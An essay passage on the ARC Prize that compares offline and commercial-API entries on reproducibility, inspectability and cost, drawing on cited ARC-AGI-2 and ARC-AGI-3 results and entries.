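The case for the offline prize is that other people can run, inspect and reproduce a winning entry. Land's experience shows how hard it is to reproduce a result that depends on a commercial model. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, OpenAI's API was unstable during the official run. Many requests failed, and the retries raised the cost and left the program with fewer candidate answers to choose from. The same code might well have scored higher if the API had been more stable. Sarbloh made 21,224 calls to a model on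 its own machine, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports no server failures.

Researchers can also inspect less of an online system than an offline one. ARC Prize publishes replays of Astra's games, so anyone can study its moves. But the Provider Adapter harness stores the model's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine the model's internals to see how it reached 99.9%. With an offline winner, a researcher can remove one component and measure how much the score falls.

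The defence that anyone can run the notebook holds only for people with access to an expensive graphics processor, though most universities could afford to rent one for a day. People who reproduce the score may still not understand it, because most open-weight models are released without their training data.

The defence is weaker the further the offline entries lag behind commercial systems. If they stayed at 24% while commercial systems solved everything, a sponsor would be paying for reproducible versions of an inferior technology. In January 2026, when the gap was still wide, the organisers explained in *ARC Prize 2025* that they were continuing with ARC-AGI-2 to track progress towards "a fully open and reproducible solution". They thought high accuracy was by then mostly a matter of engineering, while reaching it efficiently still required new ideas. Eleven months later they had four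 entries above 85% on a machine worth about $50 a run. That is a good return on $700,000, even if much of the improvement came from the open-weight models.

ARC-AGI-3 has not reached that point. An offline score on it is useful for comparing methods. For example, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* runs two programs with the same model on the same machine and finds that one does much better. No commercial leaderboard offers such a clean comparison, because companies use different models and hardware and charge different prices. Whether AI can play these games at all is a separate question, and two months before the offline contest closed, Astra had already shown that it can.
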